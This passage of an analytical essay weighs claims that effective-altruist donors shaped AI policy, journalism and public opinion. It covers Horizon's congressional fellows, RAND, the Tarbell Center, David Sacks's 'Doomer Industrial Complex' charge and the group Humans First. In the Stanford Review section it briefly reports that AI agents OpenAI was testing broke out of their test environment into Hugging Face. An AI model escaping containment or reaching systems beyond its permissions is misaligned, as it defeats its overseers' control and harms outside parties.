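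The evidence that fellows changed what their offices did is weaker. Bordelon wrote that they appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills, and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy, and an aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Licensing also had support that did not come from fellows. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already urged Congress to adopt it, and Bordelon named no Horizon fellow in the office of Hawley, the plan's co-author.

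The same gap appears in the later case of Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Effective altruists tend to favour such controls, but so do national security hawks with no connection to Open Philanthropy. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

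People disagree about whether the policies favoured companies with ties to the donor. Raji argued that only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, could cope with a licensing regime, so a licence would protect them from competitors. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden exactly those companies and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Both effects are possible, and which is larger depends on where the law sets the threshold and how much compliance costs. OpenAI's Altman wanted licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed them in June 2023 because they looked like "picking winners". The licensing plan has not become law, so nobody has observed its effect on competition.

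Bordelon therefore documented the payments and some influence over the first intake, and implied the rest. Skaggs's demand for disclosure rests on the payments alone, not on all five premises, since voters may reasonably want to know who pays the people in a senator's office even if those people change nothing. Stretton went further, telling Bordelon that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy was a philanthropic funder whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, and calling it the AI industry assumes that its grants serve his investments.

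### RAND and the Biden executive order

Fellowships were a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending on policy work in Washington. CSET, which depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, received $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million more in 2021. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million the next month for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both grants at his discretion. He had been CSET's founding director, had worked in the Biden White House and at one point sat on Horizon's advisory board. In September 2023 he also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

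In the month of the first grant, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said the document was not yet final. Even so, the staffers had seen a proposal that outside experts had no chance to criticise.

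Politico wrote about RAND again in December 2023, reporting that the think tank had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. The order, which Biden had signed on 30 October, required developers of the most powerful models to report on them to the government. The Washington Examiner later quoted Matheny as having told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a major executive action due the following week.

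This is better evidence of influence on policy than anything in the reporting on Horizon, because the head of the organisation claimed the influence himself. But think tanks exist to inform policy, and a government that wants technical advice will often ask RAND. To show that the donor wrote the order through RAND, critics would also need evidence that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to recommend. Hiday had already rejected that idea in October, telling Bordelon that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing RAND's analysis. He also said that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". The order lasted only until January 2025, when President Trump revoked it.

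Another piece from Politico's series, which also circulated as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, described how the newcomers' warnings sounded to more established people in Washington. A biosecurity researcher called their arrival "an epic infiltration" and asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation from funders linked to effective altruism. One anonymous opinion is weak evidence of infiltration, but the request for anonymity suggests that at least one expert thought it was risky to criticize the dominant funder, as one might expect in a field where so much of the money comes from one source.

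### Other fellows on outside payrolls

Horizon was not the first organisation to pay for technical staff in Congress, and Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to others that do. These include TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to Capitol Hill since 1973. In 2023 AAAS added a group of congressional AI fellows with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

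Stretton's rule would bar the AAAS fellows from AI policy more clearly than it would bar Horizon's. All five companies sell AI products or the chips that run them, so a new law could directly raise or lower their profits. A critic who accepts the AAAS fellows but rejects Horizon's must therefore object to something other than payment by an interested party.

Some differences between the programs might justify that. AAAS is an old institution with many other activities, and five companies that compete with one another will not always want the same law. Horizon was a year old when Bordelon wrote about it, and one donor with a definite view of AI risk had supplied most of its start-up money. But Horizon's policy is to refuse money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship. The two programs raise different worries, mainly financial self-interest for the AAAS fellows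 and one donor's outlook for Horizon's.

Wealthy individuals have also helped place staff in government. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus* counted at least 24 people placed in federal agencies by a programme linked to Schmidt, the former Google chief. Venkatasubramanian told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook". Outside money for political staff was already controversial in 1969, when the Ford Foundation's grants to Robert Kennedy's former aides angered members of Congress.

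A rule that treated all these programmes alike could require every fellow to name the original donor as well as the intermediary, and could bar fellows from working on bills in which that donor has a stake. The second requirement would keep AI fellows off AI bills, removing some of the few people working on them who understand the technology. Supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy agreed in 2023 that its network had grown because Congress lacked staff with that knowledge. Zwetsloot said he would prefer permanent in-house experts and hoped that programmes like his would become unnecessary. Congress could make them unnecessary by paying for in-house experts itself.

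### How the story spread

In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, published in Fortune four days after the Politico report, Lazzaro (2023) retold the report as a story about technology money in politics. She compared the fellowships with the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on election spending and with the nearly $69 million that five large technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. The first Horizon cohort cost about 4 per cent of that sum. Lazzaro also made the claim stronger by writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, although Horizon had published the fellows' biographies on its website, which Bordelon had used as a source.

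The partisan details also changed as others repeated the story. Two of the four senators Bordelon named as hosts were Republicans, but *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published in Semafor in December, described the report as being about fellows in Senate Democratic offices. According to Tani, supporters of faster AI development had been trying to show that effective altruists aligned with Anthropic were influencing Democratic staff and the Biden administration.

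The Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, published its own investigation of Horizon on 6 November 2025. It repeated Stretton's criticism from 2023 but concentrated on export controls, which restrict sales by American chipmakers such as Nvidia. The academic critics Bordelon quoted had instead feared that Horizon's fellows would help the big AI companies by drawing attention away from their present conduct. The Examiner pointed to one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee who had supported export controls and another who had researched them at the Commerce Department. Both received offers to stay in government.

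By the newspaper's own count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which does not fit a claim of partisan capture. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. Horizon told the newspaper that its donors and fellows spanned the ideological spectrum and that host organisations decided what fellows worked on.

The criticism did not stop the programme. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute*, an unofficial reference page, reports more than 150 placements over three years, with over 90 per cent of those placed moving into full-time policy jobs, and an expansion to state government in Texas. If these figures are about right, the fellowship's longer-term effect comes mainly from the careers it starts. That supports Horizon's claim to be fixing a shortage of talent, but it also means that disclosure during the fellowship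 covers only the first year or two of a career that the donor's money made possible.

Tani reported that the critical coverage, especially Politico's, had bothered Open Philanthropy, and that in the months before his article the organisation had hired more political communications staff and changed its name.

### Reporters on a donor's payroll

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which opened in 2022, places journalists in newsrooms much as Horizon places people in government offices. Its main programme starts with three months of training, followed by nine months at a news organisation and possibly a further year. Tarbell's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Applicants take a work test, then interview with Tarbell and with the newsrooms. The cohort grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Hosts have included Bloomberg, Time,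 NBC News, The Guardian, The Verge, the *Los Angeles Times* and *MIT Technology Review*.

Almost all of Tarbell's money comes from donors who appear elsewhere in this dispute. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a database of public grants, lists about $26 million from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied 89 per cent and Jaan Tallinn 8 per cent, with smaller sums from the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Although Tarbell has many donors, it would be in serious trouble without Coefficient Giving. The Herfindahl index of concentration for its funding is about 0.80, compared with 0.54 for AI safety philanthropy as a whole in 2025.

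Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, describes two firewalls in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One keeps donors out of Tarbell's work, and the other keeps Tarbell out of the newsrooms' work. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC News and the parent company of The Verge told Tani that fellows answered to the outlets' own editors.

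#### The NBC case

In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had used legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was also a Tarbell donor. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

OpenAI had a point about the disclosure. Readers of a story about how a company treats its critics would want to know that one of those critics helps fund the reporter's salary, and they learned this only after OpenAI complained. In its complaint, OpenAI did not dispute the reporting itself, according to Tani. Crosson took this as a sign that OpenAI would rather attack the reporter's funding than answer the findings. A media executive whose outlet had worked with Tarbell told Tani that OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy.

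Other outlets besides NBC also fell short. *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026), published by Fox News in August 2026, reported that Time and The Verge were not telling readers about Tarbell's role in funding their AI reporters. Fox stressed that an investor in Anthropic backs Tarbell, which raises the wider question of donors' shareholdings. Tarbell can ask for disclosure, but the host newsroom controls what appears beside the article, so any promise of transparency from Tarbell depends on each newsroom's practice.

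Tani also had an interest to declare, since Semafor had briefly employed a Tarbell fellow. It ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. He thought that fellows had produced legitimate scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he suggested that editors think twice before accepting reporters from an outside organisation with a point of view when few people trust the media.

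#### Do the stories lean the donors' way?

The most direct attempt to answer this is the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* (14 November 2025). The newspaper reviewed articles by that year's fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. A few stories covered AI's benefits, but the same reporters often wrote critical stories too.

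The review did not check whether AI reporters at the same outlets without Tarbell's support covered safety less often, and the newspaper itself observed that negative headlines attract more readers. The topics it listed included deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, the energy use of data centres and the effect of chatbots on people with eating disorders. Several of these are the kind of present-day harm that Raji and Venkatasubramanian accused Open Philanthropy's network of neglecting. That many of the fellows were writing about such topics does not fit the theory that donors were paying for stories about human extinction. A fairer test would compare each fellow's output with that of colleagues on the same desk, and with the outlet's coverage before the fellow arrived.

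Tarbell's messages to applicants and donors provide stronger evidence. In *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a notice on a forum for effective altruists, Tarbell sought people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It argued that journalists can lead public debate, "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold AI companies to account. In a fundraising appeal on Manifund, Tarbell listed journalists' doubts that such AI will arrive within 20 years as one of the problems with existing coverage.

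Tarbell regards scepticism about powerful AI as a problem, so it has a view on the question its fellows will cover. None of this amounts to instructing a reporter, and Tarbell says it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". Tarbell also publishes Transformer, an outlet with stated core views about AI. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the main funder and says staff and contributors do not agree on everything.

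### Two figures: 80 journalists and $7,600

Two numbers recur in the attacks on Tarbell. Critics have said that it has put 80 journalists into newsrooms, a claim that seems to come from a May 2026 story reposted as *cult like effective altruism spreads* (2026). *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a polemic in The Dossier, claims that Tarbell pays journalists an average of more than $7,600 for every article it supports.

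The Dossier attributes its average to Tarbell's "own public accounting" but does not show the calculation or which grants it counted. Tarbell's published terms make the figure plausible but do not confirm it. An earlier call, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, offered grants of $1,000 to $15,000, and by June 2026 the upper limit was $20,000 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). The money can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's time, so a two-month investigation might use up $7,600. The average also applies only to reporting grants, not to the fellows, who earn a salary however many articles they write.

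The figure of 80 looks too high as a count of reporters working inside newsrooms. The 2024 and 2025 cohorts together had 23 fellows, and the programme was small before that. The number is easier to reach if it includes everyone who has received a reporting grant. Tarbell had committed about $400,000 in grants over four years, according to Abu-Fadel, which would pay for about 53 stories at $7,600 each. If nobody received two grants, the 53 recipients and 23 fellows add up to 76 people, before counting any other cohorts. This rough estimate suggests that 80 could be close to the number of journalists Tarbell has funded, even though it is far too high for the number embedded in newsrooms.

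### Who chooses the stories

The Dossier's better argument is that choosing which pitches to fund is already an editorial decision, so Tarbell's staff have no need to see or shape the stories afterward. A panel of judges scores the applications for reporting grants, and staff decide when the judges disagree. Staff do not see or shape a funded story before publication.

That is correct, and it applies to any organisation that funds journalism. Tarbell's firewalls protect reporters who already have grants, but not those whose pitches failed. Its list of topics also has some effect before anyone applies. In the June 2026 round, Tarbell asked for explainers and for work on AI companies, policy, labour, governments and militaries, and China. The list leaves room for stories the donors would dislike, but a reporter covering the medical benefits of AI would have to work harder to fit it.

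Other funders of journalism face the same objection. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the Gates Foundation has given more than $250 million in grants to journalism, including to NBC and The Guardian. The Charles Koch Institute ran a fellowship that combined training with a subsidised job at a news organisation, and Columbia Journalism Review lists the Washington Examiner among the hosts. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Fund for American Studies, a conservative charity, has started to place opinion writers at The Washington Post and The Boston Globe. OpenAI itself has supported local news and newsroom fellowships through two other non-profits. These examples make it hard to treat Tarbell as a special case, unless the objection is to its donors' opinions. They do not excuse poor disclosure at NBC or Time.

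In October 2026, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell would spend $10 million on newsrooms and ambitious reporting projects by the end of 2027. That is about 25 times what it had committed in grants over the previous four years. Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000. The first, for $480,000, goes to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and another $250,000 goes to an NPR desk that covers politics, money and power.

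Newton had already been an independent judge for Tarbell's smaller reporting grants, according to Creative Writing News, and his newsletter, Platformer, had also worked with the centre. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered with Platformer's editorial decisions. There is no evidence that Newton helped award the money for his own show, but a judge for one Tarbell programme has become the first beneficiary of another, and a larger fund will produce more such overlaps.

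The larger grants also make host newsrooms more dependent on Tarbell. A newspaper can lose one fellow without much trouble, but a desk that depends on a $250,000 grant may have to close if Tarbell does not renew it. The new fund's priorities include how AI companies and allied political groups influence politics and regulation. Coefficient Giving's influence on AI policy is a legitimate subject for the same kind of reporting, but a journalist seeking a grant to investigate it would be applying to an organisation that got 89 per cent of its recorded funding from Coefficient Giving.

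## The claim that fear of AI is manufactured

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich effective altruists and said their "propaganda money" had changed the American debate. "Doomer" is a disparaging word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Roytburg (2025) reported the post for Fortune in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, under a headline about a $1 billion plot. The charge is broader than the ones about fellows and reporters because it concerns what the whole public thinks about AI and why.

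### From "AI panic" to "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has written a book on the backlash against technology companies and publishes a newsletter called AI Panic. Some of her work blames the media for fear of AI. In May 2024 she wrote a primer, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, with co-authors from the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, two think tanks that generally favour light regulation of technology. The primer goes back to 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, compared one of the company's chatbots to a young child and set off weeks of news stories that did not depend on donor money.

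Weiss-Blatt's website lists her articles, including one on how effective altruism funded the "AI existential risk" ecosystem with half a billion dollars and another called "Panic-as-a-Business is Expanding". She mapped hundreds of organisations that promote strict rules or a halt to advanced AI, and concluded that this "inflated ecosystem" was a top-down movement with no grassroots base.

In the spring of 2025, Sacks warned Republicans about an astroturfed campaign by what he called the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", a name he had shortened by November. Both versions borrow from President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex", in which arms makers and the armed forces shared an interest in high military spending. Such shared interests can exist without a secret agreement, so they are not enough to establish Sacks's claim about a propaganda campaign.

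### The billion dollars

The figure in the Fortune headline comes from Weiss-Blatt, who, according to Roytburg, calculated that Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest source. The word "plot" seems to be Fortune's, since Roytburg does not quote Sacks using it.

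Weiss-Blatt explained the sum in a post on X, preserved in *Test Information Space*, an online collection of bookmarks. She started with two earlier totals from public data, $500 million and $883 million. Neither included a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. Adding the gift brings the totals to about $1.17 billion and $1.55 billion, which she gave as $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. She did not give a start or end year for either total.

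So the total passes a billion only because of one gift, which is 57 per cent of the smaller sum and 43 per cent of the larger. The gift was in cryptocurrency and is presumably why Buterin is on her list of donors. The value of such a gift depends on when the recipient sells it, and the institute may not have spent the money yet.

Even without that gift, though, the total is about $1 billion if the count runs to the end of 2025. Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on the dangers of future AI models by October 2023, and it reports another $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. The other funders on Manifund's list gave about $157 million in 2025. These amounts add up to just over $1 billion, before counting other donors' earlier gifts or the last months of 2023, so Weiss-Blatt's figure is the right order of magnitude.

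The billion dollars is a total for the whole field, however, and much of the field does technical research. Sacks called it propaganda money, but checking that claim would require knowing how much was spent on persuading the public, and nobody seems to have worked this out. The Tarbell Center, a journalism charity, is one of the clearer cases of money meant to affect what the public reads. Its recorded grants since 2022 come to about $26 million, or 2.6 per cent of a billion dollars.

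The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, gave a larger figure of $5.9 billion for effective altruists' spending over six years, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). That sum includes left-of-centre political causes, lobbying and grants to non-profits generally. Moskovitz and Tuna have given a little over $4 billion to everything they support, including work on malaria, so most of the $5.9 billion cannot have gone to AI.

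### What Sacks has to show

Sacks argues that a few donors fund most of the groups that warn about AI, that these groups act in concert, and that their activity made the public distrust AI. He concludes that this distrust does not reflect real risks or people's experience of the technology.

His opening claim is well supported, since Coefficient Giving alone supplied about 72 per cent of the philanthropic money in 2025. But at least some of the loudest fear was spread with little money. Weiss-Blatt herself gives an example in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a later article in the same series, which describes Stop AI as a loose group of volunteers without the big donors' backing. The San Francisco Bay Area group, which blockaded OpenAI's offices, had four full-time members and about 15 volunteers. It was also one of the most alarmist groups anywhere, with slogans about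 everyone dying.

### Shared donors and shared plans

Sacks's next premise is that the groups act in concert, and a common donor is not enough to show it. The best evidence Weiss-Blatt has found is a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit led by the campaigner Tristan Harris. She quotes its stated purpose as policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk] community". The funder openly paid for groups to sound more alike, but the grant does not show whether they did. The money also came from the Future of Life Institute, which has its own donors, and not from Open Philanthropy.

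Her Techdirt article on effective altruism's "bait-and-switch" offers a different sort of evidence, quoting old forum posts in which members of the movement discussed how to present it to outsiders. In 2011 one influential member advised a careers group to talk in public about lives saved and to "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk could not be the movement's public face. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI safety charities, agreed that year that they should be "kind of quiet about it". According to Mollie Gleiberman's dissertation, which the article draws on, the movement from the beginning discussed global poverty with newcomers and AI among its core members.

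These posts are evidence against Sacks's charge, because people who set out to frighten the public about AI are unlikely to have advised one another for years to keep quiet about it. The posts do show people planning a message together, and a donor who joined because of malaria nets might feel misled. Some of those people also disliked the tactic, and a 2019 guide told members to mention a wide range of causes so that nobody would feel tricked.

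#### The Stanford Review's links

In October 2026, The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most detailed case so far that warnings about AI were coordinated. It alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI down and cited a sequence of events as evidence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. In August, METR and Redwood Research published a technical report on the break-in. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace.

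The newspaper then connected the people involved through jobs, grants, forum accounts, a marriage and former relationships. Some of these links are very weak, given their dates or the kind of record they come from.

Page Hedley helps lead Guidelight AI Standards, one of two non-profits that supported the open letter. The Review ties him to Bankman-Fried because he was a director at Longview Philanthropy, a former grantee of the FTX Future Fund. The Review dates his time there to 2024 and 2025, so he arrived more than a year after the FTX money stopped.

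His colleague Steven Adler gave to the Jobs and Democracy PAC in April 2026, and the Review traces most of that committee's money back to Anthropic through another group. Campaign finance records can show that two donors supported the same committee, but not that they discussed it. The Review also counts Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute against him, but the institute promotes technological progress, so it is an unlikely place to learn to fear AI.

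The timing of Coxon's resignation is better evidence. His account on X was less than a week old and had no followers. *The Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and within 15 minutes three accounts had reposted the thread, including Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Coxon must have arranged the interview beforehand, and Calvin and Kokotajlo may well have known that the thread was coming. So the launch was planned, as it often is when people leave a company in protest, but the Review does not report that a donor asked him to resign or told him what to write.

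The open letter was clearly coordinated, with 1,300 signatories, and it named the two non-profits that had helped. The Review found that Encode's backers include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It says that Tallinn founded and leads both, although he was one of several founders of the institute. With these corrections, the Review's account describes a group of people who know each other, share a worry and organised quickly when an incident seemed to confirm it. The incident was real, and the Review accepts that the slowdown they asked for might reduce the danger.

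#### What a network map can show

DataRepublican, a pseudonymous conservative writer, announced a map of the effective altruism network in September 2026, shortly after Coxon's post. Such maps draw a line between any two organisations when money or a person has passed from one to the other. They can help uncover undisclosed interests, but they also make a field look more tightly knit than it is.

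Suppose one donor gives a grant to each of 100 groups. There are 100 payments. If the map also joins every two groups that have a donor in common, the number of lines between groups is

100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950

and not one of them need represent a conversation. Any field with one dominant donor will produce this picture, whether it works on AI, malaria or medieval music.

DataRepublican also saw a sign of coordination in how quickly Democrats, AI executives and safety advocates took up Coxon's post. By DataRepublican's account, right-wing influencers soon afterwards began asking whether it was a campaign, and several traced the same money to the same movement. Those influencers were probably reacting to each other in public, and the people who took up Coxon's post may mostly have been doing the same.

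### Did the money change public opinion?

Sacks offered one piece of evidence that donors' spending causes fear of AI. He said that 83 per cent of people in China think AI does more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. His figures match those from a 2024 international Ipsos survey, in which the share was 40 per cent in Canada and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. The donors in this dispute spend far less in those two countries than in the United States. China differs from all three countries in its government, media and recent economic growth, any of which could account for the gap.

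A better test is whether concern about AI rose when spending did. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent at the end of 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent by August 2023 and was 50 per cent in 2025. Concern stayed flat in 2024 and 2025 even though Open Philanthropy's AI grants in those two years came to $519 million, well above its AI total for the previous eight years.

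Concern jumped in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT, when many people used such a system for the first time. The jump also followed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, so campaigners may have contributed to it. If they did, it was through a letter that cost very little. The polls do not rule out that the spending had a slower effect, or that concern would have fallen without it. But they make it hard to argue that more grant money reliably produces more fear.

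Nor is the distrust a habit of the left, as one might expect if left-leaning donors had produced it. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cites Pew's finding in 2025 that 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

#### What people are afraid of

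People mostly do not fear what the donors talk about, which suggests that the donors did not plant the fear. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than extinction. Adelstein supports the movement, but research by the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, also found that existential risk came last among people's concerns about the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

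There are other explanations for the backlash against AI. A report carried by the Miami Herald in 2026 discussed it alongside job cuts at Meta, buyout offers at Microsoft and a fall of about 150,000 in American technology jobs between 2022 and 2025. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* lists parents and child safety advocates worried about chatbots, unions representing workers from taxi drivers to actors, and residents who do not want a data centre nearby. These groups have separate grievances and, according to the article, are unlikely to form a lasting coalition. A coordinated campaign would presumably have given them more in common.

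Weiss-Blatt agrees that the extinction message did not move people. In a summary on Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory page for her newsletter, she writes that years of such stories "failed to resonate with the public". Although she is Sacks's main source, her view contradicts the claim that the campaign brainwashed people.

People inside the field say much the same about its record. A report by Social Change Lab, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, found that most advocacy had been led by experts and aimed at insiders. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* goes further, saying that AI safety work traditionally excluded the public by design. For most of the time that Sacks's billion dollars was accumulating, the groups were trying to reach officials and researchers. That may be a fair ground for complaint, but it is different from the claim that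 fear of AI is manufactured.

#### A newer kind of campaign

The critics have a stronger case about what came next. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that warnings centred on extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation for psychological reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. It advised campaigners to talk about concrete harms instead. Some of its authors are campaigners themselves, at the Seismic Foundation. By April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer was reporting on online creators who took money to talk about the risks.

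An advocate who fears extinction but campaigns about children or data centres because those issues work better can be accused of insincerity. But the public already had these worries about AI, and the advocates found out what they were and joined in. Over time, money spent this way could still make the distrust larger and better organised, and polls from 2025 don't show how far that has gone.

The audience for the debate about extinction also grew. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Coxon's post had brought an esoteric argument to millions of people, who learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent. By then the public had also read about the Hugging Face attack. Separating the effects of the post and the attack would require a survey that asked about both.

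### Humans First

Humans First fits Sacks's description better than any other organisation in the field. It introduced itself in March 2026 as a non-partisan movement that would put AI's future "in the hands of everyday people", but staff of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, had set it up.

Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, told Transformer that he began discussing the idea in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the center. Allen had been using the phrase "Humans First" for his own views since at least that May. He did not share the center's expectation of disaster, but he thought its warnings could support a social movement. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California. Members of the center also asked around for someone to lead the group's conservative wing.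 Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who now runs another AI safety group, recommended Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left wing.

#### The attack in March 2026

The conservative writer Jordan Schachtel broke the story in his newsletter, The Dossier. *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reported that Zhang and Agarwal had incorporated Humans First and that their employer had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The group's website did not mention Zhang or Agarwal. Schachtel wrote that nearly all the people on its early Instagram account were staff of organisations close to effective altruism.

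Sacks shared the article while Humans First was holding a meeting for about 75 people in a Manhattan church. He called the group "a censorship power play" in a post that drew 21 million views, and Elon Musk found the story "troubling". NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* covered the meeting and the attack. Jeremy Ornstein of Humans First told the network that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and lent it money that the group would repay from donations. Allen said nobody had "head-hunted and stooged" him. The center replied on X that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better.

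In a follow-up, The Dossier claimed that NBC had acknowledged its core findings, including that the group existed to make effective altruist priorities palatable to conservatives. But NBC had presented that as Schachtel's view. The follow-up also pointed out that the Tarbell Center paid the NBC reporter's salary, as it does for several reporters on this beat. That is relevant, but the most damaging detail in NBC's story, the loan, came from Humans First itself.

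The charge of censorship has much weaker support than the charge about origins. Schachtel cites no proposal by Humans First to restrict speech. He infers one from the idea that people who write AI safety standards will end up deciding what AI systems may say. The campaign that NBC described asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies and their investors, and the pledge named Anthropic among 11 companies, according to Spitfire News. If the group were a front for Anthropic, the effective altruists' favourite company, it would probably have left Anthropic off the list. The group also backed an AI bill of rights proposed by Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida.

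#### The reply, and the loan

A month after the church meeting, Humans First relaunched as a conservative organisation with Kremer as chair. She told the Washington Examiner that left and right worked too differently. Transformer reported that the attacks were also a significant reason for the change. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left the organisation.

In May, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, signed a letter from Humans First asking the president to have the most powerful AI models vetted before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the letter criticized "unelected elites", meaning the heads of AI companies. The letter does not seem to have gained the group much support in government. A source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in Humans First had any access to the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

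Kremer said that Humans First had taken nothing from Moskovitz, that she did not know him, and that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years. Open Philanthropy gave the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. If that funding stopped then, the gap was about two years. Even if Moskovitz gave Humans First nothing directly, the center he had helped to fund paid for the group's start with a loan. Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was.

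#### Is it astroturf?

At its launch, Humans First came close to astroturfing. Professional advocates conceived it with Allen, registered it, lent it money and recruited its leaders, while its public material referred to everyday people. The group answered a reporter's questions about the loan, but its website gave visitors no indication that there was one.

Among the supporters, Kremer and Allen had their own political followings long before anyone at the center called them. Schachtel concedes something similar about Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had signed a related declaration. He writes that the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." This account is more accurate than his headline, and it largely contradicts the claim that the views are manufactured.

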